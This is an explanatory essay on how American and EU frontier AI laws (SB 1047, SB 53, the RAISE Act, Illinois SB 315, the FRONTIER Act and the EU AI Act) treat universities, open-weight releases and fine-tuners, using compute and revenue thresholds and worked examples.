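All versions required developers to be able to shut down a covered model, although the early ones did not apply this requirement to models with the safety exemption. The February version defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. If that meant anyone who had downloaded a copy, developers subject to the requirement could not have published a model's weights and still complied, because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

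The June 5 text limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or by operators of large computing clusters. It also made an exception for models released under licenses available without the licensor's discretion or separate negotiation, which seems to describe most open licenses. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The privacy committee then restricted the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, and let developers build the shutdown capability into their hardware rather than the model. It wrote that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final text applied the same limit to the covered model itself, so a company that had published its weights only had to be able to shut down its own copies.

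Operators of large computing clusters kept a separate duty to be able to shut down any machines that a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. They would also have had to identify such customers and ask about their plans. These requirements covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that minimum would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. A researcher who rented a small part of such a cluster would not have faced these checks under the bill.

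### Three developers under the first and final texts

A university that trained a mid-sized model with 10²⁴ operations would have used compute worth about $1 million at the price above. Under the February text, the model would have been covered in 2024 only if its developers expected it to perform like one trained with a hundred times the compute. If the compute needed for that performance halved every year, a model of this size would reach the 2024 standard in a little under seven years. The university would then have had to certify the model's safety or adopt the full set of safeguards. Under the final text, the university would have had no obligations, however well the model performed, because its compute was worth only 1% of the minimum.

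The bill may never have covered public universities. Every version defined a developer as a "person", a term that included individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". That suggests the bill would have applied to Stanford but not to the University of California as an institution, although individual professors there might still have been covered. Few researchers would have wanted to rely on this reading without a lawyer, but the cost test meant they largely didn't need to.

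The final text would have imposed no duties on a start-up that spent $100,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model, because either the original model was too small to be covered or the start-up's spending was far below the $10 million minimum. The February text was less clear. Its main duties applied to non-derivative models, but its rules on reporting safety incidents and on periodic reviews applied to developers of covered models in general. A start-up might have been exempt as an "application developer using sourced models", but it was unclear whether this included someone who changed the weights. By June, the drafters had limited both rules to developers of original models. The February text also required original developers to set "reasonable requirements" for people who made derivatives, so a start-up with no direct legal duties might still have had to accept new license terms.

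Both versions would have covered a company that trained a model with $200 million of compute and published the weights. The February version would have required the company to prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, and barred it from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text kept that ban and also required the company to test the model, publish its safety protocol with sensitive details removed, send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, correctly says that developers could still open-source a covered model after safety tests, but the company would have had to defend that decision in court if something went wrong.

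The later changes reduced this risk. The June 5 text defined "reasonable assurance" as less than full or practical certainty, and the final text replaced that standard with reasonable care, the familiar standard in negligence cases. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Civil penalties for violating the developer's safety duties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A late report that harmed no one would not have led to a penalty, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance.

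If a violation caused harm, the company would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one, plus damages, including punitive damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived this liability or shifted it to users, so the disclaimers common in open licenses would not have protected the company.

To judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". The bill did not distinguish open models from closed ones for this comparison, so a company that published its weights risked being compared unfavorably with developers of closed models. A cautious company might have kept its weights private, and university researchers would then have lost access to them.

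### Changing the thresholds and sharing compute

Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members would have included one person from the open-source community, two academics, and experts in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity. The agency would also have had to consider comments from academics and open-source developers.

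Neither the agency nor the board could lower the dollar minimums, which would change only with inflation. If regulators reduced the training threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, a model trained with $10 million of compute would still not be covered. This gave universities considerable protection, because unless the legislature changed the law, a project could be covered only if its compute was worth more than $100 million, or more than $10 million if it fine-tuned a covered model. The same limit would have prevented regulators from acting quickly if a model below the minimums proved dangerous.

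The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster to support research and widen access to computing power. A group of 14 people, including representatives of universities and labor organizations, would have designed the cluster and tried to place it within the University of California. Their plan would have been due by January 2026. CalCompute could have helped academics more than the bill's safety duties hurt them, especially since those duties applied to almost no academics in the final text. But the bill provided no money for the cluster, and planning would have started only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

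### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to a test based on size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill did not account for whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he worried that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

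Newsom was right that training cost is an imperfect guide to danger, and the legislature had made it a worse one by dropping the performance test in June. But dropping the test also gave small developers a clear way to know they were not covered. A law based on how people use AI could cover developers that SB 1047 would not have, such as a university laboratory that trained a cheap diagnostic model for hospitals.

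## American frontier AI laws since 2025: compute and revenue tests

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York and Illinois followed with laws that use almost the same definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated set of amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

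The table compares the texts of the three laws, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier developer is anyone who meets the compute test, and a large frontier developer also meets the revenue test.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
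|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Short report at release; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protections | Same release report and ban on misleading statements; incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York, plus whistleblower protections |
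| Extra duties of large frontier developers | Published safety framework; risk assessments in release reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus annual registration, fees and a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Same as New York |
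| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for registration |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Clause on universities | None | Exempts academic AI research at accredited institutions in the state | None |
| Clause on open weights | None | None | None |

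### The two-step test

A developer whose training compute totals no more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of the three laws, however capable its model is. Above that threshold, the duties depend on the developer's revenue.

Suppose a non-profit institute with $40 million in annual revenue trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on donated machines and publishes the weights. Publishing the weights counts as deployment under all three laws, because they define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. The institute would therefore have to post a report with seven items: the institute's website, a way to contact the institute, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It could put all of this in the model card, the description developers usually publish with a model. It would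 not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

It would also have to report critical safety incidents. If a stranger used a downloaded copy to help build a weapon that killed a hundred people, the institute would probably have to notify California within 15 days of discovering this, and New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. None of the laws requires the institute to monitor what people do with their copies. In California and Illinois, if employees who work on safety incidents reported a catastrophic danger, the institute could not punish them for it, and it would have to tell them about this protection.

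The laws' civil penalties apply to large frontier developers, so an institute of this size would face none for failing to do these things. To comply, a small non-profit would have to write a few paragraphs and watch for incidents, a far smaller burden than the $200,000 compliance bill that stopped a worthwhile release in the earlier hypothetical example.

A wealthy university would be worse off. Private research universities with hospitals can easily take in more than $500 million a year, and none of the three laws excludes tuition, grants or patient fees from revenue. If such a university in Chicago trained a model above the compute threshold, it would appear to be a large frontier developer. It would need a safety framework and annual audits and could be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations, even if it gave the model away. The revenue test counts the whole institution's income,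 so it treats a university that spends a small part of its budget on AI the same as a company that sells AI.

These laws may not cover state universities. New York and Illinois define a "person" much as SB 1047 did, in a way that seems to exclude government bodies. SB 53 does not define the word, so the University of California's status is less clear than it was under SB 1047.

The new laws also dropped SB 1047's $100 million minimum for compute costs, which would have permanently exempted cheaper projects. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and prices halved every two years, they would cost $12.5 million in six years, which a well-funded academic consortium might be able to pay. SB 53 revives the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help academics reach that scale, but work on it again depends on funding from the legislature.

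### Compute spent on fine-tuning

All three laws add the compute used for a model's original training to the compute used for any fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer" later makes. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total and becomes a frontier developer. Companies near the threshold therefore need to track the total compute used for each model.

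The rule is harder to apply when different people do the original training and the fine-tuning. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tunes it with 10²¹. The fine-tuned model is arguably still a frontier model because the original training counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up has used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it has no obligations as a frontier developer.

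Illinois's definition omits California's words about how much compute the person has used. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The most natural reading still requires the start-up itself to have supplied the compute, but a cautious lawyer might add the original company's computing operations to the start-up's. Even then, a small start-up would only have to file the short release report and incident reports and provide whistleblower protections, and it would face no civil penalty. Illinois seems unlikely to have meant to cover hobbyists who fine-tune large models, but the legislature could have avoided the doubt by copying California's wording.

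Under California and New York's wording, a model can exceed the compute threshold without any company having to report on it. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵, the final model is over the threshold but neither company is a frontier developer. Unlike SB 1047, these laws have no separate threshold for large-scale fine-tuning.

### New York's academic exemption

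New York kept the exemption for academic research in its final amendments to the RAISE Act. The act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which research institutions in the state share computing power.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption, but describes New York's as covering accredited colleges and universities without mentioning that they must be in the state. This limit matters because the Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Columbia could publish a frontier model as part of its research without having to report to New York, but MIT could not rely on the exemption if it published the same model and people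 in New York used it. The exemption would also not cover an independent non-profit laboratory, an international group of volunteers, or a company founded by Columbia professors.

The words "to the extent" suggest that Columbia would lose the exemption for a model it sold commercially. It is less clear whether Columbia would keep the exemption if its researchers published a model's weights and companies started using them. Publishing is a normal part of academic research, but the Act does not define "academic research". The exemption helps only New York universities that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, since those below the threshold have no duties under the Act.

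Another amendment may have been more valuable to researchers outside the exemption. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original RAISE Act also covered smaller models made by distillation, which a small laboratory can afford on a budget far too small for 10²⁶ operations. The final version covers a distilled model only if it meets the ordinary compute test.

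### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

The newer laws omit SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the shutdown requirement that had worried open-weight developers. A large frontier developer has to explain its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow that plan, and publish the results of its assessments. The laws do not forbid a developer from releasing a risky model's weights if its plan permits the release.

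This changes both the size of the penalties and what triggers them. In the earlier example, SB 1047's penalties could have reached $20 million for a first violation, but they depended on harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's maximum is lower, but a company could owe $1 million for a late report that harmed nobody. That is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so it seems unlikely to determine whether such a company publishes a model.

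A company can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If it commits to outside testing before every release of weights, skipping one test is a violation, so it has more freedom if it commits only to considering such tests. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle ten topics, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. California and Illinois require developers to describe only how they "approach" the same topics, although Illinois also requires auditors to check what developers do.

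All three laws preserve existing duties and remedies, so people injured by a model can still sue for negligence. A victim's lawyer might cite a developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions the developer considered necessary, which gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Violating the new rules does not generally give victims a new right to sue. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations of their laws. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. It allows safety employees to sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and courts can award attorney's fees to those who win. Safety employees at the hypothetical non-profit could therefore sue it under SB 53, though it could not face a civil penalty.

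### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but divides developers into three groups based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Release reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
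| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a safety framework, registration and an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The sponsors' earlier discussion draft set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The new spending test suits universities better. The wealthy university in Chicago would exceed the revenue threshold many times over, but it would almost certainly not spend $1 billion on AI development in three years, so it would stay in the lowest group.

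However, any frontier developer, including those in that group, could be fined up to $1 million per violation of the bill's reporting rules, with each day counted as a separate violation. The small non-profit could be fined up to $10 million for publishing its release report ten days late, compared with nothing under the three state laws. The exception for inaccurate statements made reasonably and in good faith does not cover missed deadlines. The bill's definition of a frontier developer also follows Illinois' looser wording on compute, so the doubt about fine-tuners would matter more under the federal bill than it does in Illinois.

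The federal bill would also broaden incident reporting. The states require developers to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them, only if this causes death or injury, a condition the federal bill drops. This could leave a non-profit whose license prohibits certain modifications unsure whether it must report every downloader who makes them.

The bill mentions open weights once, listing "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights could therefore need a new release report. This adds a step to the kind of release that academic users depend on, though the burden is modest for a large company and making the weights public does change the risk.

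The licenses are for the outside organizations that assess very large developers, and developers would not need one to train or release a model. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but the registration provisions do not let the government reject a model because of its risks.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Developers could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million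 per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

This power would apply to frontier developers of every size, so it could reach a non-profit that had never had to write a safety framework. It would be most useful before an open release, because an order could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. An official who suspected a serious danger would therefore have a reason to act then, when there is the least evidence about how people will use the model.

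### Present scope and future changes

Supporters emphasize how few developers these rules cover. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal bill, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Obernolte's office, that the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, not on startups. Critics, including Nvidia and the Cato Institute, warn about future government restrictions.

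Both sides can cite the statutes. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A developer planning to release open models over the next decade could reasonably take this as a warning of future regulation.

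Regulators have little power to extend coverage on their own. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consult academics and the open-source community and consider whether developers could tell before training that a law would apply to them. Regulators in New York and Illinois can also recommend changes, but neither state's law expressly lets them alter the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. Under SB 1047, regulators could have moved the compute threshold in either direction.

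Regulators would have more freedom over what covered developers must do. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The federal Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and decide which changes to a model count as substantial. These powers could make the rules more expensive for companies that release open weights, but they would not extend the rules to a laboratory that trains models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

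The relationship between state and federal law is less settled. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary named the three state laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal bill. The original version would have given developers one set of rules in these areas, but the revision might let a state set a lower compute threshold and argue that its law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

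As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full revised text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats take control of the House in January, and bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so the sponsors may have to start again.

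Some opponents object even to narrow bills. In February 2026, the White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable", although the bill used the same compute threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. The bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The supporters have the better argument on coverage. A small laboratory has duties under the three state laws only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and changing that would probably take a new law. The critics are predicting what legislatures will do, and the current definitions cannot disprove that prediction. It matters more to a company deciding whether to build its business on open models than to a student whose project will be finished in a year.

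### Proposals that work through liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product-liability claim against their developers. People harmed by a system, as well as federal and state attorneys general, could sue on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. The bill has no compute or revenue threshold, and someone who substantially modifies a system could be liable as a developer.

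The AI LEAD Act would be a much bigger change for universities and fine-tuners than SB 53. If a student fine-tuned a small open model to give medical advice, the model would be far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a patient who followed bad advice might try to sue under the AI LEAD Act. The patient might already have a negligence claim under state law, and would still have to prove that the system caused the harm. The bill's aim is reasonable, because small models can injure people too. But of the measures discussed here, it comes closest to what critics originally feared, which was lawsuits against people who build or adapt small models.

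Illinois legislators considered the opposite approach in SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. They could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The exemption would cover a company that published a frontier model's weights even if it had been careless, so victims would lose much of their protection. A university with a smaller model would not be exempt, although its model would probably be less dangerous.

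The Manhattan Institute has proposed an antitrust safe harbor for laboratories that release open weights on a schedule. A laboratory that publishes an older model alone helps its competitors without getting anything from them in return. If several laboratories agreed to publish on the same timetable, each would gain access to the others' models, but competitors who coordinate their releases risk an antitrust suit. The safe harbor would remove that risk, but it would not protect a laboratory from claims by people its model had harmed or stop other developers from using the published weights for distillation. Universities would benefit as users of the released models if enough laboratories found the protection worth the loss of control.

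## The European Union's rules: research and open-source exemptions

The EU AI Act can apply to a model trained with a thousandth of the compute that triggers the American state laws. That includes projects a university could afford, so the exemptions for research and open-source work matter much more in Europe than New York's academic exemption does in New York.

### The tiers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, as in the earlier examples, 10²³ would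 cost $100,000.

The threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or predict the weather, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ could still qualify. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. Several models in its original list of examples had used less compute than the new threshold, but they came from academic groups and research non-profits and were trained only for research. The Commission decided such models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

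The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning that it is among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so a research consortium that trained a model just above the threshold might well succeed, but it would have to comply with the systemic-risk duties until the Commission agreed.

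| Model | Test | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Over 10²³ operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation for the authorities; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training data; an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| Open-source general-purpose model | Same, plus a free license, public weights and no monetization | Copyright policy; public summary of training data |
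| Model with systemic risk, open or closed | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | All the duties of a general-purpose provider, plus notification within two weeks, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Someone else's general-purpose model, modified | Modification used over a third of the original compute | General-purpose duties, limited to the modification; full systemic-risk duties if the original model had systemic risk |

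Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small laboratory could therefore be fined up to €15 million, however little it earns, whereas the non-profit institute in the previous section faced no civil penalty under the three state laws. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It has promised a proportionate approach, and nothing suggests that it would seek the maximum fine from a laboratory over a missing document, but a university's lawyers will still take that maximum into account.

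The Act applies to providers who place models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this rule remains after this year's amendments. When a group of volunteers or institutions releases a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case. Someone who agrees to coordinate a volunteer project could therefore take on legal duties that the other members do not have.

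The rule for modified models resembles the 25% cut-off in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, but it has a fallback. Fine-tuners who do not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it can use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The Commission expects that few modifications currently exceed these limits.

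### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. "Putting into service" means supplying a system directly to its first user or using it oneself. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption covers a laboratory's own use of a system and a direct handover to a research partner. They consider the words "sole purpose" a weakness because many projects have mixed aims. If a hospital laboratory works with a company that hopes to sell a diagnostic product, it may be hard to say when the work stopped being purely scientific.

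Article 2(8) is more useful for such a project. It exempts research, testing and development, including commercial work, until the system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption does not cover testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions. For that, a laboratory must either follow the Act's rules for such tests, which include writing a testing plan, or join a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that public authorities supervise.

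The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exemption for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader. It exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties of general-purpose providers, without mentioning the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

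### The open-source exemptions

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses. In the 2024 wording, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, this exemption excludes high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those with special transparency duties, such as chatbots. It also covers only systems, meaning models combined with other components such as a user interface. Developers who publish a general-purpose model must rely on Article 53(2), which exempts them from fewer obligations.

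Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. A related provision exempts them from appointing an EU representative. To qualify, developers must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a license limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. Developers also lose the exemptions if they charge for the model or collect personal data in return for access, though they can sell optional support.

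An exempt developer still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's reason is that people who download a model's weights cannot tell what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright. The policy must provide for identifying and respecting copyright holders' objections to text and data mining of their work. A university group that trains on web pages collected by someone else may find this harder than writing a model card, since it would have to find out whether the collectors checked for objections. Even so, these two duties require far less work than evaluating a model for systemic risk.

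According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model with systemic risk loses the exemption, and its provider must meet every obligation whatever the license. Legislators created the exemption because they reasoned that publishing a model's weights and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties are meant to achieve. Publication does not show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so it makes sense to still require testing. The case for requiring documentation is weaker, because the developer of a very large open model may have to repeat what it has already published.

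### Does publishing a model end the research exemption?

Wernick and Meding argue from the Act's wording that publishing a model can end the research exemption. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) protect research only until the model is placed on the market, and Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals and public bodies, even if they charge nothing. If uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, the researcher has the same duties as a company, and Wernick and Meding think those duties could extend to the whole project behind the model.

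One reply is that publication is part of research. The authors acknowledge this view but cite the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. They argue that, on this definition, the investigation can be complete before anyone uploads the model. This argument is weak because other scientists often need the model to check the result, and a result that nobody can check contributes less to knowledge. However, counting publication as research would help researchers only under Article 2(6), because the other two exemptions would still end when the model reached the market.

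The stronger reply is that a model reaches the market only "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, interprets this as supplying goods in a business-related context, judged by factors such as how regularly someone supplies the product and what they intend. A non-profit can meet the test, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies something occasionally does not. A student who uploads one model with a thesis seems much closer to the hobbyist than to a business. A laboratory that releases a new version every few months with money from an industrial partner is harder to classify.

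Wernick and Meding prefer a broader reading of "commercial" that would include professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that governments are likely to use many of the high-risk systems it regulates. They argue that the Act would fail in its purpose if "commercial" excluded public bodies. But the definition of putting into service does not require commercial activity, and a welfare office that builds its own system for scoring benefit claims has put that system into service. The Act would therefore cover the office even if publishing a thesis model did not count as commercial.

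The paper also notes that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers, the people who use an AI system, not for providers. It takes this as a sign that providers need not be commercial in the ordinary sense. Another explanation is that providers who give models away as a hobby did not need a separate exemption, because the commercial-activity condition already excluded most of them.

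The Commission's guidelines can support either side. Their examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository, without specifying whether the upload must be commercial. But the Commission adds that the examples must be read together with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide, which restores the commercial condition. Its remark about non-commercial research models suggests that it does not want to regulate them, though it made the remark to explain the 10²³ threshold and did not exempt academic models above it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. The Commission's view still matters a lot in practice because it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

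Wernick and Meding consider two further objections to their position. The first is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom. They answer that the Act already implements this freedom through its exemptions, which overlook how AI researchers publish. This answer is incomplete because European courts interpret unclear laws in line with the Charter, which gives them a reason to read "commercial activity" narrowly. The second objection is that product-safety law applies to finished products, which research models usually are not. They respond that an AI system may keep adapting after release, so it may be impossible to say when it is finished. This response applies to a system that continues to learn, but not to a fixed set of weights published with a paper.

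They also agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, even for scientists, but they object that duties written for manufacturers are a poor way to identify those models.

An ordinary academic upload probably does not make a researcher a provider. But Wernick and Meding are right that none of the exemptions expressly protects publication, and doubt alone can have a chilling effect. They expect university legal departments to be cautious, although they concede that research organizations are unlikely to be an enforcement priority. They also report that the research ethics rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which published their paper in 2026, require authors to comply with the AI Act. An author may therefore have to consider the Act before submitting a paper, even if the Commission would never investigate.

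The precautions available to researchers can conflict. Wernick and Meding suggest stating that a model is intended for scientific research, which would support the claim that the release was not commercial. But if the researchers write that limit into the license, the model no longer qualifies as open-source under Article 53(2). If the Commission then decides that the release was commercial, they would have to provide the full technical documentation. A permissive license is safer in this respect because they would have, at most, the two remaining duties.

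The paper proposes that the EU amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation of when academic publication triggers the Act's duties. It also proposes giving research institutions the concessions that small companies receive. Both changes seem sensible, and the EU would give up very little by issuing an interpretation if, as the guidelines suggest, it never meant to regulate these models.

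### A student uploads a model

Suppose a doctoral student in Helsinki downloads an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. A company trained it with 6 × 10²³ operations. The student trains it further on Finnish texts about medicines, using 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and uploads the result to a public repository with a conference paper.

The original model is a general-purpose model because it generates text and its training used more than 10²³ operations. The student would become the provider of the modified version only by using more than a third of the original training compute, which in this case is 2 × 10²³ operations. At the price used above, the fine-tuning cost about $20, and reaching the limit would cost about $200,000. If the company had never disclosed its training compute and the student could not estimate it, the fallback limit would still be more than a thousand times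 what the student used.

The student therefore has no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, regardless of whether the upload was commercial, whether publication counts as research, or which license the student chose. Wernick and Meding's argument affects researchers who train their own models, but for general-purpose models it hardly affects the much larger number who fine-tune. A fine-tuner who has read only their paper could easily worry about duties that do not apply.

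The answer would be less certain if the student's research group had trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ operations. The model would be above the general-purpose threshold, so the group would have to argue that its release was not commercial. If that argument failed and the model had a permissive license, the group would need a copyright policy and a data summary. With a research-only license, it would also need both sets of documentation. A group that planned for this before training could probably meet the two basic duties without much trouble, but working out afterwards where the data came from could take weeks.

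Adding a public web page where visitors can ask the fine-tuned model questions could also bring in the rules for high-risk systems, because a model with a user interface can count as an AI system, as Wernick and Meding point out. The original company's license might also matter. If the company had clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, the Commission would treat whoever built the model into a system and placed it on the EU market as the model's provider. The student could then be responsible for a model that someone else had trained, if the web page counted as a commercial activity.

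### High-risk systems and research prototypes

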